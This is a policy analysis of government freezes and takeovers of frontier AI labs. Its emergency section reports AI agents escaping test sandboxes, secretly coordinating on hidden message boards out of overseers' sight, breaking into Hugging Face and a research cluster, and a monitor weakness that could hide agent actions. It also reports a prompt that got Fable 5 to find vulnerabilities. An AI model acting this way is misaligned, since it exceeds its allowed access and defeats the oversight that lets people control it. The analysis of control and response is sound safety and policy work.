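A freeze stops one lab while its competitors keep training. It may even help them, because they can hire the frozen lab's researchers, take on its customers and rent the chips it had been renting. The state ends up guarding models that other developers match and then surpass. Whether the freeze stays useful for as long as the state needs it depends largely on how fast that happens.

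### How quickly a lead disappears

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, combines models' scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. If a lab leads by L points when the state freezes it, and rivals keep up that pace, the lead lasts

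**L / 14 years**

A two-point lead lasted about seven weeks at the pace of September 2026. A rate of 15 points a year also gives seven weeks when rounded.

jhallard guessed that rivals would overtake a seized model within a quarter, and the length of real leads suggests that, if anything, they would need less time. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position changed hands 17 times after February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for roughly a year from March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months.

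The formula is less reliable for any single model, because progress comes in jumps. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it scored 0.8 points more than its nearest rival, which works out at a lead of three weeks, but it was still top of Epoch AI's data twelve weeks later. Epoch's margin of error puts that model's score between about 159 and 166, so a two-point lead may not be real. Rivals may also have stronger unreleased models. A custodian probably could not tell to within a month when the frozen model had fallen behind.

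The pace of progress can change. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so a two-point lead would have lasted four months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024. It could accelerate again if labs' own models help them more with research, and a lab under a full freeze would be the only one without that help.

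### When anyone can download an equivalent

A frozen model loses a different kind of value when an open-weight model, which anyone can download, becomes equally capable. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open models were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, making up 8 points would take nearly seven months. The four-month figure is lower mainly because Epoch counts an open model as caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months.

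Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fits this pattern. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* called it clearly the strongest open model ever released and noted that Moonshot had far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. The model scored 157.3 when it came out in July 2026, a level the best closed models had passed a little over four months earlier.

These figures may make open models look better than they are, because their developers appear to tune them more aggressively to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

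A frozen frontier model will thus probably have a downloadable equivalent within four months to a year. After that, a thief would gain much less from stealing the weights, and the custodian could reasonably spend less on guarding them, unless the model has a dangerous skill that a general index doesn't capture. If the government froze the lab to keep the model's abilities out of circulation, the freeze would no longer serve that purpose, because anyone could download a model with similar abilities.

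### Why the same model gets cheaper to build

Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model took C operations (individual calculations) to train and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a similar model takes

**C / rᵗ**

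The table applies this to a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. The comparisons rely on Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power used to train well-known models.

| Yearly reduction | Operations needed after two years | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | About half of GPT-4's training |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | Less than DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of January 2025 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | Less than phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model |

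After two years, the estimates differ by a factor of 400. A competitor would still need a large data centre under the lowest estimate, but under the highest, a university could probably afford the training, and guarding the original weights would achieve very little. The high figure would have to hold for both years, though, and a method that saves computing power in a huge training run may save much less in a small one.

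Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers labs with about a tenth of the frontier companies' computing power, as several Chinese developers have. Waiting for more efficient methods to close the gap would take such a lab about 25 months if efficiency tripled each year, 15 months if it rose sixfold and 7 months if it rose sixtyfold. Open models have caught up faster than the slower rates imply, probably in part because their developers copy the frontier companies.

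Methods spread when researchers change jobs or gossip, and when outsiders reconstruct them from what their inventors have published. Seeing that something is possible also encourages others to put more effort into it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power.

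Labs can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI thinks this may reduce the computing power required several-fold. A freeze with service lets rivals keep collecting answers. A full freeze stops this, but rivals keep the answers they have already saved. MiniMax, a Chinese lab, may have obtained 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude. In the case of DeepSeek-R1, about 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on much of the model's skill to other models.

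Epoch doubts that all this copying makes up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Distilled models can do well on the tests their makers had in mind but poorly elsewhere, and small ones lose much of the original's ability. A lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. Most notable advances have come from labs with plenty of computing power, so freezing one would leave its imitators with less to copy. That could slow the field a little, unless the lab's researchers made the same discoveries for a new employer.

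### What decays inside the lab

If the state pays the researchers well enough that only 5 per cent leave each month, even with no experiments to run, 54 per cent remain after a year and 29 per cent after two. If the state lays people off, foreign staff may have little time to find a new employer. US rules have generally given workers on H-1B and O-1 visas up to 60 days.

Labs normally learn each other's methods by hiring each other's researchers. Competitors can still hire a frozen lab's researchers and learn its methods, but the frozen lab has no use for new researchers and so learns nothing from competitors. The researchers who stay also fall behind. Labs spend most of their computing power on experiments, according to Epoch AI, and a researcher who has run none for a year has missed much of what researchers at other labs have learned.

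The software decays less noticeably. Training code depends on particular versions of other programs, drivers for particular chips and accounts with cloud companies. Security certificates expire, and suppliers withdraw old versions. An engineer restarting the system on new machines two years later may run into dozens of small faults, each of which someone once knew how to work around.

Unused chips still lose value because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. In early 2025, Amazon told investors it had cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five because technology was changing faster, particularly in AI. A lab that stores its chips for two years would restart with equipment well behind its rivals'.

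Renting idle chips would cost far more than keeping key researchers. At full capacity, Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $37 billion a year, while paying 200 researchers $10 million each would cost $2 billion. Passing the contracts to another lab would save the rent, but the state would then be supplying a competitor and would have to find new chips before a restart.

### What nuclear weapons suggest about lost knowledge

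In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh asked whether the world could lose the ability to make the bomb. They interviewed dozens of current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers had computer programs and decades of records, but they also relied on judgement, such as how far to trust a program's prediction for a new design. Newcomers developed this judgement over years by working with experienced designers and seeing which predictions held up in tests.

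MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it, this judgement would disappear, and a country that wanted the bomb again would partly have to reinvent it. They pointed to how slowly the first weapons spread. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the US plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but did not test a copy until 1949. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, took more than five years to test a bomb after deciding in 1947 to build one. Both countries also had to produce plutonium, which accounts for part of the delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi called this uninvention only in a qualified sense, because later designers would still know that a bomb was possible.

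Their argument requires everyone to stop, so it applies better to an international halt than to a freeze of one lab. Rivals that keep training models also keep training researchers, some of whom a frozen lab could later hire. A country whose last weapons designers had died would have nobody to hire. The tacit knowledge behind AI models also seems easier to rebuild, at least for people already in the field. Rivals took months to follow o1, while copying the bomb took years.

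Knowledge specific to one organisation is easier to lose, as the United States found with Fogbank, a classified material used in its W76 warhead. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. When the government needed more to refurbish the warheads, it discovered that the plant had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that the problems had cost $69 million and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

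The records would not have been enough in any case. Los Alamos later explained that the new Fogbank failed because a modern cleaning step removed an impurity from one of the ingredients. The original workers had not known that the material depended on this impurity. A lab's best training run may depend on a similar accident, such as a quirk in how an old program sorted the data. Engineers who tidied up the program before a restart could lose the benefit without knowing why.

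The United States has also tried to preserve its nuclear expertise. Since it stopped explosive tests in 1992, its laboratories have maintained its warheads through the stockpile stewardship programme. Staff take warheads apart to look for signs of ageing, simulate explosions on supercomputers and recreate some of the conditions with giant lasers. In Nevada they run subcritical experiments, which use plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Every year the laboratory directors report whether the weapons still work and whether the country needs to resume testing.

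Stewardship has kept a community of designers at work for three decades, but it costs far more than storage. Congress provided about $19 billion for all nuclear weapons activities in 2024, including refurbished warheads and new factories. Robert Civiak, a physicist who once reviewed the weapons budget for the White House, argued for a cheaper approach called curatorship, in which technicians replace worn parts with near-identical ones and avoid changing the design. A custodial freeze is closer to curatorship, while a freeze that must let the lab return to the frontier is closer to stewardship.

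Model weights don't need the maintenance that warheads do. A warhead's tritium decays by about 5.5 per cent a year, and its explosives and plastics slowly change. Weights can be copied exactly, and a short calculation called a checksum will show whether a single number has changed. If the custodian also keeps the software needed to run the model, it should work just as well in ten years, even if nobody there knows how to train another. But warheads stay useful for longer, because a rival's newer bomb doesn't make an old one much less of a deterrent, whereas a ten-year-old model would be far less capable than newer ones.

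A particular model is also harder to uninvent than a weapon, because it can be copied. One surviving copy is enough to restore it, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

### Keeping a restart possible

Restarting the service is easier than restarting frontier training. To restart the service, the custodian needs chips, engineers who can run the model on them, and new filters against the tricks attackers have learned during the freeze. To restart training, the lab also needs researchers, working systems and up-to-date methods.

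The table gives rough guesses of how many people four precautions would require at the invented lab of 770 employees from the earlier example. That lab needed 11 insiders for a freeze and 101 specialists to train, post-train and design new models, which were also rough guesses.

| Precaution | What it preserves | Extra people | How long they work on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved training state | The interrupted run, its data and its software | 5 | A few weeks, then occasional checks |
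| Documentation | Reasons for past choices, known faults, failed experiments | The 101 specialists and 10 interviewers | One to three months, part-time |
| Periodic exercises | Evidence that the systems still start | 20 | Two weeks, twice a year |
| Retained core team | Judgement and working relationships | 40 to 101 | The whole freeze |

Saving the training state takes few resources, so the custodian should do it unless officials fear the model itself. The saved files should record how the chips were arranged, because engineers may have to convert the files before a different set of chips can use them.

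Documentation has to start at once, because it depends on people who may leave within weeks. Interviewers should ask which parts of the system break and which ideas failed, since researchers rarely write up their failures and a new team could waste months repeating them. But a thorough handbook is also a security risk, because a spy could copy it along with the weights, while know-how spread among a hundred people is hard to steal. The custodian could split the handbook into parts and give nobody access to all of them.

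A team that didn't write the handbook could test it by restoring a checkpoint, starting a short training run and recording everything that goes wrong. Y-12 might have discovered its Fogbank problem years earlier if it had made a small batch now and then. Even a short run technically breaks a freeze on training, so the government could allow an exception modelled on subcritical experiments, with a small, weak model, a fixed limit on operations and an observer who watches the team delete the trained model.

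The limit would need regular review as methods improved. A run of 10²² operations uses a ten-thousandth of the computing power of a run of 10²⁶. If the computing power needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 6 each year, the smaller run could match the frozen model after about five years. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, that would take a little more than two years.

Retaining a core team adds the most difficulty to a freeze. If the state keeps all 101 specialists, it has nearly the same staffing problem as it would if development continued, but without the work that makes people want to stay. Keeping 40 is more realistic, if they cover every specialism and have something worthwhile to do. Some could study the frozen models where the rules allow, and others could test rival labs' models for the government. The lab would have to recruit another 61 specialists before it could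 compete again. Restarting with 40 experienced people should take less time than the nearly three years xAI needed from scratch, but it would probably still take many months.

A government that never intends to restart the lab can skip all four precautions, but it has to decide this early, before the staff leave. Unnecessary interviews waste a few weeks, whereas failing to interview the people a restart would depend on could make the decision not to restart irreversible.

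### Days, months and years

The table shows how the main losses build up if the best score on Epoch's index rises by 14 points a year, 5 per cent of the lab's researchers leave each month, and the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 6 each year.

| Length of freeze | Rise in the best score | Researchers who remain | Computing power needed to match the frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
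| 2 weeks | 0.5 points | 98% | 93% of the original |
| 6 weeks | 1.6 points | 93% | 81% |
| 6 months | 7 points | 74% | 41% |
| 1 year | 14 points | 54% | 17% |
| 2 years | 28 points | 29% | 3% |

After a freeze of a few days, engineers can usually reload the latest checkpoint and continue. The state doesn't need a restart team because the regular staff are still there, and most will wait if officials give a credible end date. Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay in 2026 was near the upper limit of this kind of pause. On the table's assumptions, the company would have lost 1.6 points from it, though researchers could keep working on other things.

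A freeze of several months uses up almost any lead. Engineers could still continue the interrupted training run, but a new one with better methods might produce a stronger model for the same money. Staff will have had time to look for other jobs, so the retained team and the handbook become essential. Governments may end up with a freeze this long without planning one. British officials took control of British Steel in a weekend and were still running it more than a year later. If officials keep extending a two-week freeze by another two weeks, employees never have a firm restart date, and nobody starts writing the handbook because the restart always seems close.

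After two years, the lab is 28 points behind where it would need to be, somewhat more than the gap between o1-mini, a small reasoning model of September 2024, and Claude Fable 5. On the table's assumptions, the old methods would also need 36 times as much computing power as the new ones to get the same result. The saved run is then mainly of historical interest, and a restart means building a new lab that owns some old weights. For a freeze that long, the state would do better to let most researchers go, keep a few archivists and guards, and plan to recruit from the rest of the industry if it wants to return to the frontier.

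## Takeovers in a safety emergency

In a safety emergency, a government takes over a lab because a model has acted outside its developer's control, or because officials judge the next training run too dangerous to start. A freeze therefore suits the government's aims, since it wants training and any risky use of the models to stop at once and gains little from better models or higher sales. Officials can accept that the lab will fall behind its competitors, though less readily if some of those competitors are Chinese.

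After an accident, the state also has to find out what the model did, why it did it and whether other models might do the same. The people who trained the model are best able to answer, so officials need to keep some of them working after the machines are shut down. If the danger is a planned run, there is no accident to investigate, and the state can simply withhold the chips. Even then, it would probably rely on the lab's evaluators to judge how dangerous the run would be.

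No government has frozen a lab for either reason. The closest evidence is from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their own work after their models broke into outside organisations.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped from their isolated computers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls Internal Model 1. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck on these tasks went looking for the answers elsewhere.

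Many of the agents did not have OpenAI's permission to communicate, but from May they left messages for one another in an internal system for distributing software. One of the company's teams noticed an agent doing this in late May, along with some forbidden internet access. When heavy agent activity crashed the system on 4 July, the leaders who handled the incident did not know about the messages. Their security team fixed some vulnerabilities and rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the messages. The company then restarted its tests.

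By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. Over the next few days they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

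A custodian who arrived on 5 July with outside security engineers could easily have made the same mistake. The engineers would have repaired the crashed system without learning that agents were using it to cooperate, unless they happened to speak to the team that had seen this cooperation in May.

### What the labs stopped

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What kept running | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
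| OpenAI, August | The intrusion, and signs that its next model was a very strong hacker | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, evaluations, products | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | An agent's unauthorised internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Products | 11 days |
| Anthropic, summer | Apparently, break-ins at outside organisations during tests | External hacking evaluations, higher-risk training environments | Lower-risk training environments, products | Several weeks |

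OpenAI's first response in July was broader than the pause it announced in August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could safely resume. It also quarantined the weights of Internal Model 1, which amounted to a custodial freeze of a single model.

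In August OpenAI had a further reason to slow down, because early evidence suggested that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to a company post in September.

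OpenAI itself decided to pause some of its frontier training and set the conditions for resuming it. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman presented the pause as keeping a commitment to intervene when models' capabilities outpace the company's ability to make them safe. Much of the work with Astra had to wait for more isolated computers and automated monitoring of the models' activity, and OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the new systems first. It estimated that the monitoring took about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covered.

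Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if the monitors raise their most serious alert and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. On 20 September, an agent in training was trying to identify a person from clues connected to a blog post. It found that a misconfigured network service let it send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone ended it.

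OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. To decide whether it could resume, it had teams of agents try to break out of copies of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. After making repairs, OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that frontier training now uses stored web pages instead of live internet access, and that OpenAI will not resume training the model involved.

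OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it had resumed. A day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). So OpenAI decided both what it had to fix and whether it had fixed it. A government that took over because it no longer trusted the lab's judgement could hardly accept that arrangement.

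Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. In a post of 31 August on its alignment and security work, it said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are sets of tasks and tools on which a model practises. Anthropic made the decision itself, as it did when it delayed a main training run by six weeks.

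### Voluntary pauses and forced freezes

These pauses are weak evidence about how a takeover would go. Both companies stopped only part of their work, chose which part, and kept selling their products. Employees kept their managers, their shares and good reason to expect their usual work to resume. OpenAI moved some of its employees to security and alignment, where they had interesting problems to solve. The pauses therefore don't show whether researchers would stay if officials stopped everything and gave no end date.

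The companies also chose when to pause and for how long, based on what they thought they could manage. The state would be more likely to use force when a lab's managers disagreed that there was an emergency or thought a halt would ruin the company. OpenAI relied on its own models to find weaknesses in its defences. A custodian who had turned those models off would have to borrow another lab's models or have people do the work more slowly.

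The pauses are more informative about the technical work. Even a willing lab with new monitoring systems took two and a half hours to stop one misbehaving run. OpenAI also had to examine its research work piece by piece before restarting it, so officials should not expect to sort safe work from dangerous work on the first day.

### The Last-minute Wake-up plan

Barnett and colleagues designed a plan called "Last-minute Wake-up" for a world in which leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has already caused substantial harm. Under the plan, governments first respond to the immediate emergency, then set up worldwide monitoring of AI chips.

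The emergency measures mostly concern a rogue model, one running outside anyone's control. Investigators would look for the machines it runs on, for instance by tracing internet addresses. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's output, might help them recognise it. But Barnett and colleagues think tracking down the copies may be "effectively impossible" if many are running on home computers.

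Other measures would stop the model from spreading and gathering resources. Cloud companies, online financial services and freelance-work sites would check who their customers are and that they are human. Security experts would search widely used systems for holes before the model found them, and publicity campaigns would urge people not to cooperate with it. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains would have safeguards to prevent one failure from causing others.

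Barnett and colleagues suggest research into three last resorts: cutting off parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses, and using cyber weapons. They don't know whether any of these could stop a model that had spread widely. The first two would also do enormous damage to the people they are meant to protect.

Few of these measures need the lab's staff. A bank, for example, can check its customers' identities without knowing how the model was trained. But the people tracing the model would want to ask its developers how many chips a copy needs, what it tends to do and how to recognise its writing. Many of the measures take preparation, because a government can order identity checks in a day but thousands of companies need longer to introduce them.

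Once the emergency is over, governments would either turn off AI chips or allow only work they could verify. They would strictly limit the computing power used for training, ban research into more efficient methods, and restrict the use and post-training of existing models that posed a risk. Taking over one lab could therefore be only an early step in the plan. A state might freeze the lab within days, then spend years negotiating similar limits for everyone else.

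### Development behind checkpoints

Hastings-Woodhouse starts from a government that intends to keep building. In her plan for a centralised US project, the technical teams must get permission to go on at four points:

- before the main training run
- after that run and before post-training
- before anyone uses the model inside the project
- whenever the project wants to give the model more access or computing power

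Each time, the teams present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. A board of technical experts must approve it by a supermajority. Other dangerous industries use the same approach. US nuclear regulators, for example, require a reactor's designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

Her reporting rules are meant to catch danger between checkpoints. Teams report at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. The project would require a report well before a model became dangerous enough to halt, to give leaders some warning. When an employee halts a run, internal reviewers examine the reasons and take any credible threat to the board and a senior official within hours. The designated person who carries out the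 halt has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people.

This would have helped OpenAI in May, when the team that saw the strange messages had no reliable way to alert the people who later needed to know about them. It might have helped less in September, when the alert arrived promptly but the system for stopping the run failed.

Both plans put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so they may lead to the same result. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to make a watertight safety case for very advanced models by the time developers can train them, so she thinks pauses are likely. If the board rejected every safety case, her project would effectively become a freeze.

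But all the researchers would still be on the payroll during such a freeze. Writing a safety case takes people who understand the new model, and the board needs experts who can find weak points in the case, so checkpoints require more staff than continued development alone. The checkpoints would also operate within an organisation whose purpose is to build more powerful AI. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if tests are inconclusive, fear of being overtaken may lead the project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe. A state that has just suffered a serious accident would do better to freeze the lab first and consider checkpoints when it is ready to restart.

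OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also divides the company's safeguards by stage, with separate measures for research, internal use and public release. The main difference from Hastings-Woodhouse's plan is that she wants Congress to give the board legal authority over the project's key decisions, authority that no company policy can grant.

### The "potential nationalization" bill

A bill in the US Senate leaves room for both approaches. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for the most advanced AI systems and bar developers from deploying them unless they complied with the programme. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

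The bill would require the department to develop options for Congress for "preventing or managing" the development of artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. These would include "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", but the bill itself would not nationalise any company. Preventing superintelligence implies a freeze before the decisive training run, while managing its development implies continuing the work under state supervision, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's project. The senators thus left the choice between these goals to a later Congress, which might have to decide quickly.

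The testing programme would help with either goal. Developers would have to hand over code, weights and details of their training methods on request. Officials who had used these powers for a year or two would know a lab's models, and some of the people behind them, before any emergency. They would also hold extra copies of the weights, which would need to be guarded.

### Objections to a pure freeze

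In a freeze, the state turns everything off, locks up the weights and sends the researchers home. This cannot reach a copy of the dangerous model that has already been stolen or has copied itself to other machines. A freeze would still prevent another escape and stop the model from using the lab's own chips, which are probably far more numerous than any it could obtain elsewhere, but the state would also need the tracing measures from Last-minute Wake-up. In the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, the agents worked from test runs inside OpenAI's research systems, and the company could stop those runs.

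If a copy of a dangerous model has escaped, a state that switches off the lab's best models might be giving up its best defence. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. But close relatives of the escaped model may share its faults, and in July the agents readily adopted goals from one another. Another lab's model would be a safer defender, if one of comparable skill were available.

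A pure freeze also sends away the people best able to diagnose the problem. OpenAI traced much of what happened to the training of Internal Model 1. During one training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them, and were rewarded for it. OpenAI also believes that the message boards began because models trained to work in teams carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. An outsider could hardly have worked this out from the weights, and would have needed the lab's staff to explain the training records.

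Outsiders still contributed a lot. The security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI, and METR and Redwood ran their own investigation. Independent investigators matter because employees may want to hide a warning that they or their managers ignored. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a procedure that could help, modelled on one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An employee with a safety concern can stay anonymous and have a representative present it to a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command.

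A custodian could keep the machines off without learning what caused the emergency. But later decisions, such as which related models can stay in service and when the freeze can end, depend on knowing the cause. Other labs need to know it too, because OpenAI expects many of their models to reach similar capabilities soon.

The most difficult objection to a full freeze is that it would prevent some safety research. Some of OpenAI's findings came from running models again after the incident. The company built a test of how often a model tries to break into the systems around it, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Investigators could run such a test in a custodial freeze but not in a full one. They would need isolated machines, and they would have to repeat the test many times. Some agents in July refused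 to take part in the attack while others were leading it, so a few good results would prove little.

Retraining goes beyond a custodial freeze. OpenAI wants to teach its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, and only further training will do that. The state could let other labs try such methods on weaker models, and leave the dangerous model unrepaired until it had decided to end the freeze. The drawback is that some questions about the model would go unanswered for months or years. But waiting would also avoid rushed repairs, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites research in which hasty attempts to correct bad behaviour led models to deceive instead.

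### The smallest team

These objections are good reasons to keep a small group of the lab's staff, but not to continue developing models. The state could impose a full freeze for the first few days, then let a closed team run the dangerous model for tests. The table gives estimates of the staff that team would need at the invented lab of 770 employees. The numbers are guesses for a lab whose products are off, since keeping them on would also require a service team.

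| Work | Lab staff needed | Outside help |
|---|---|---|
| Identify copies and hand over accounts | 11 | Security contractors, cloud companies |
| Reconstruct what the model did | 6 | Government investigators, security companies |
| Explain how training shaped its behaviour | 8 | Researchers from other labs |
| Run it on isolated machines | 5 | Cloud engineers |
| Design tests and interpret the results | 6 | Independent evaluators |

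The total is 36 people, about three times as many as a simple freeze needs but less than a quarter of the 157 that frontier development needs in the same example. Their work also takes longer than handing over keys. OpenAI published its main findings 37 days after it linked its agents to the intrusion, and its whole staff was cooperating. If a fifth of the employees left each month, about 76 per cent would remain after 37 days, so the state would have to start with 33 investigators to finish with the 25 it needs.

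Keeping 33 people for six weeks is easier than keeping a whole research programme together. Many of them would probably want to know why their model had misbehaved, and the state could offer generous pay and promise not to punish honest mistakes to encourage them to stay. The main risk is losing a few essential people, above all the eight who can explain the model's training. Officials should identify those eight before they announce the takeover.

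## Takeovers to prevent misuse or theft

A government that fears misuse or theft is worried that the wrong people could use a model or steal its weights. A model that finds flaws in software, for instance, can help a bank repair them or a criminal break in. The government may have no complaint about how the model behaves, because it does what its users ask. This differs from the case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where the models themselves were the problem.

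To prevent misuse or theft, the state needs control over who can use the model and who holds the weights. Halting training doesn't provide this control, since criminals can still misuse the existing model or try to steal it.

Further training still matters indirectly, because each stronger model is another target for theft, even before its release. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that insiders could misuse an unreleased model, or that it could leak to adversaries. She suggested assessing the most capable models inside each company about once a quarter. If an assessment found that a lab could not protect its next model, it would make sense to halt training until the lab could.

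### Withdraw, vet or secure

A state can withdraw the model from everyone, restrict it to users it has vetted, or secure the weights while the lab continues development. The staffing figures below are guesses for the hypothetical lab of 770 employees.

| | Withdraw the model and lock up its weights | Restrict it to vetted users | Secure the weights and keep developing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Ends | Falls | Continues unless the lab also limits access |
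| Theft of the weights | Becomes harder | Remains possible while the model runs | Becomes harder, but there are more models to guard |
| Legitimate users | All lose the model | Only unapproved users lose it | Keep it |
| Essential lab staff | 11 | 43 | 157, plus security engineers |

Securing the weights during development takes the most staff, because the lab needs people for its whole research programme and for defences against the most capable states (RAND's SL5), which no lab yet has.

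In June 2026 the US government withdrew two Anthropic models from everyone, in effect, and then let vetted users have one of them back.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting trusted organisations find and fix flaws in their software before attackers exploit them.

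Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

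At about 1 p.m. the next day in Washington, according to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued instead, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department require a single company to get an export licence without first making a public rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations also let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk but did not explain why these models posed it.

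Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to anyone abroad or to a foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

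Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed on. The programmer Simon Willison had set up a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and he lost access at 9:59 p.m., according to his *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). That was 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

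By 14 June senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing the release of Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) puts the list at about 100 US companies and government agencies. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5, which had stayed off until then, worldwide the next day.

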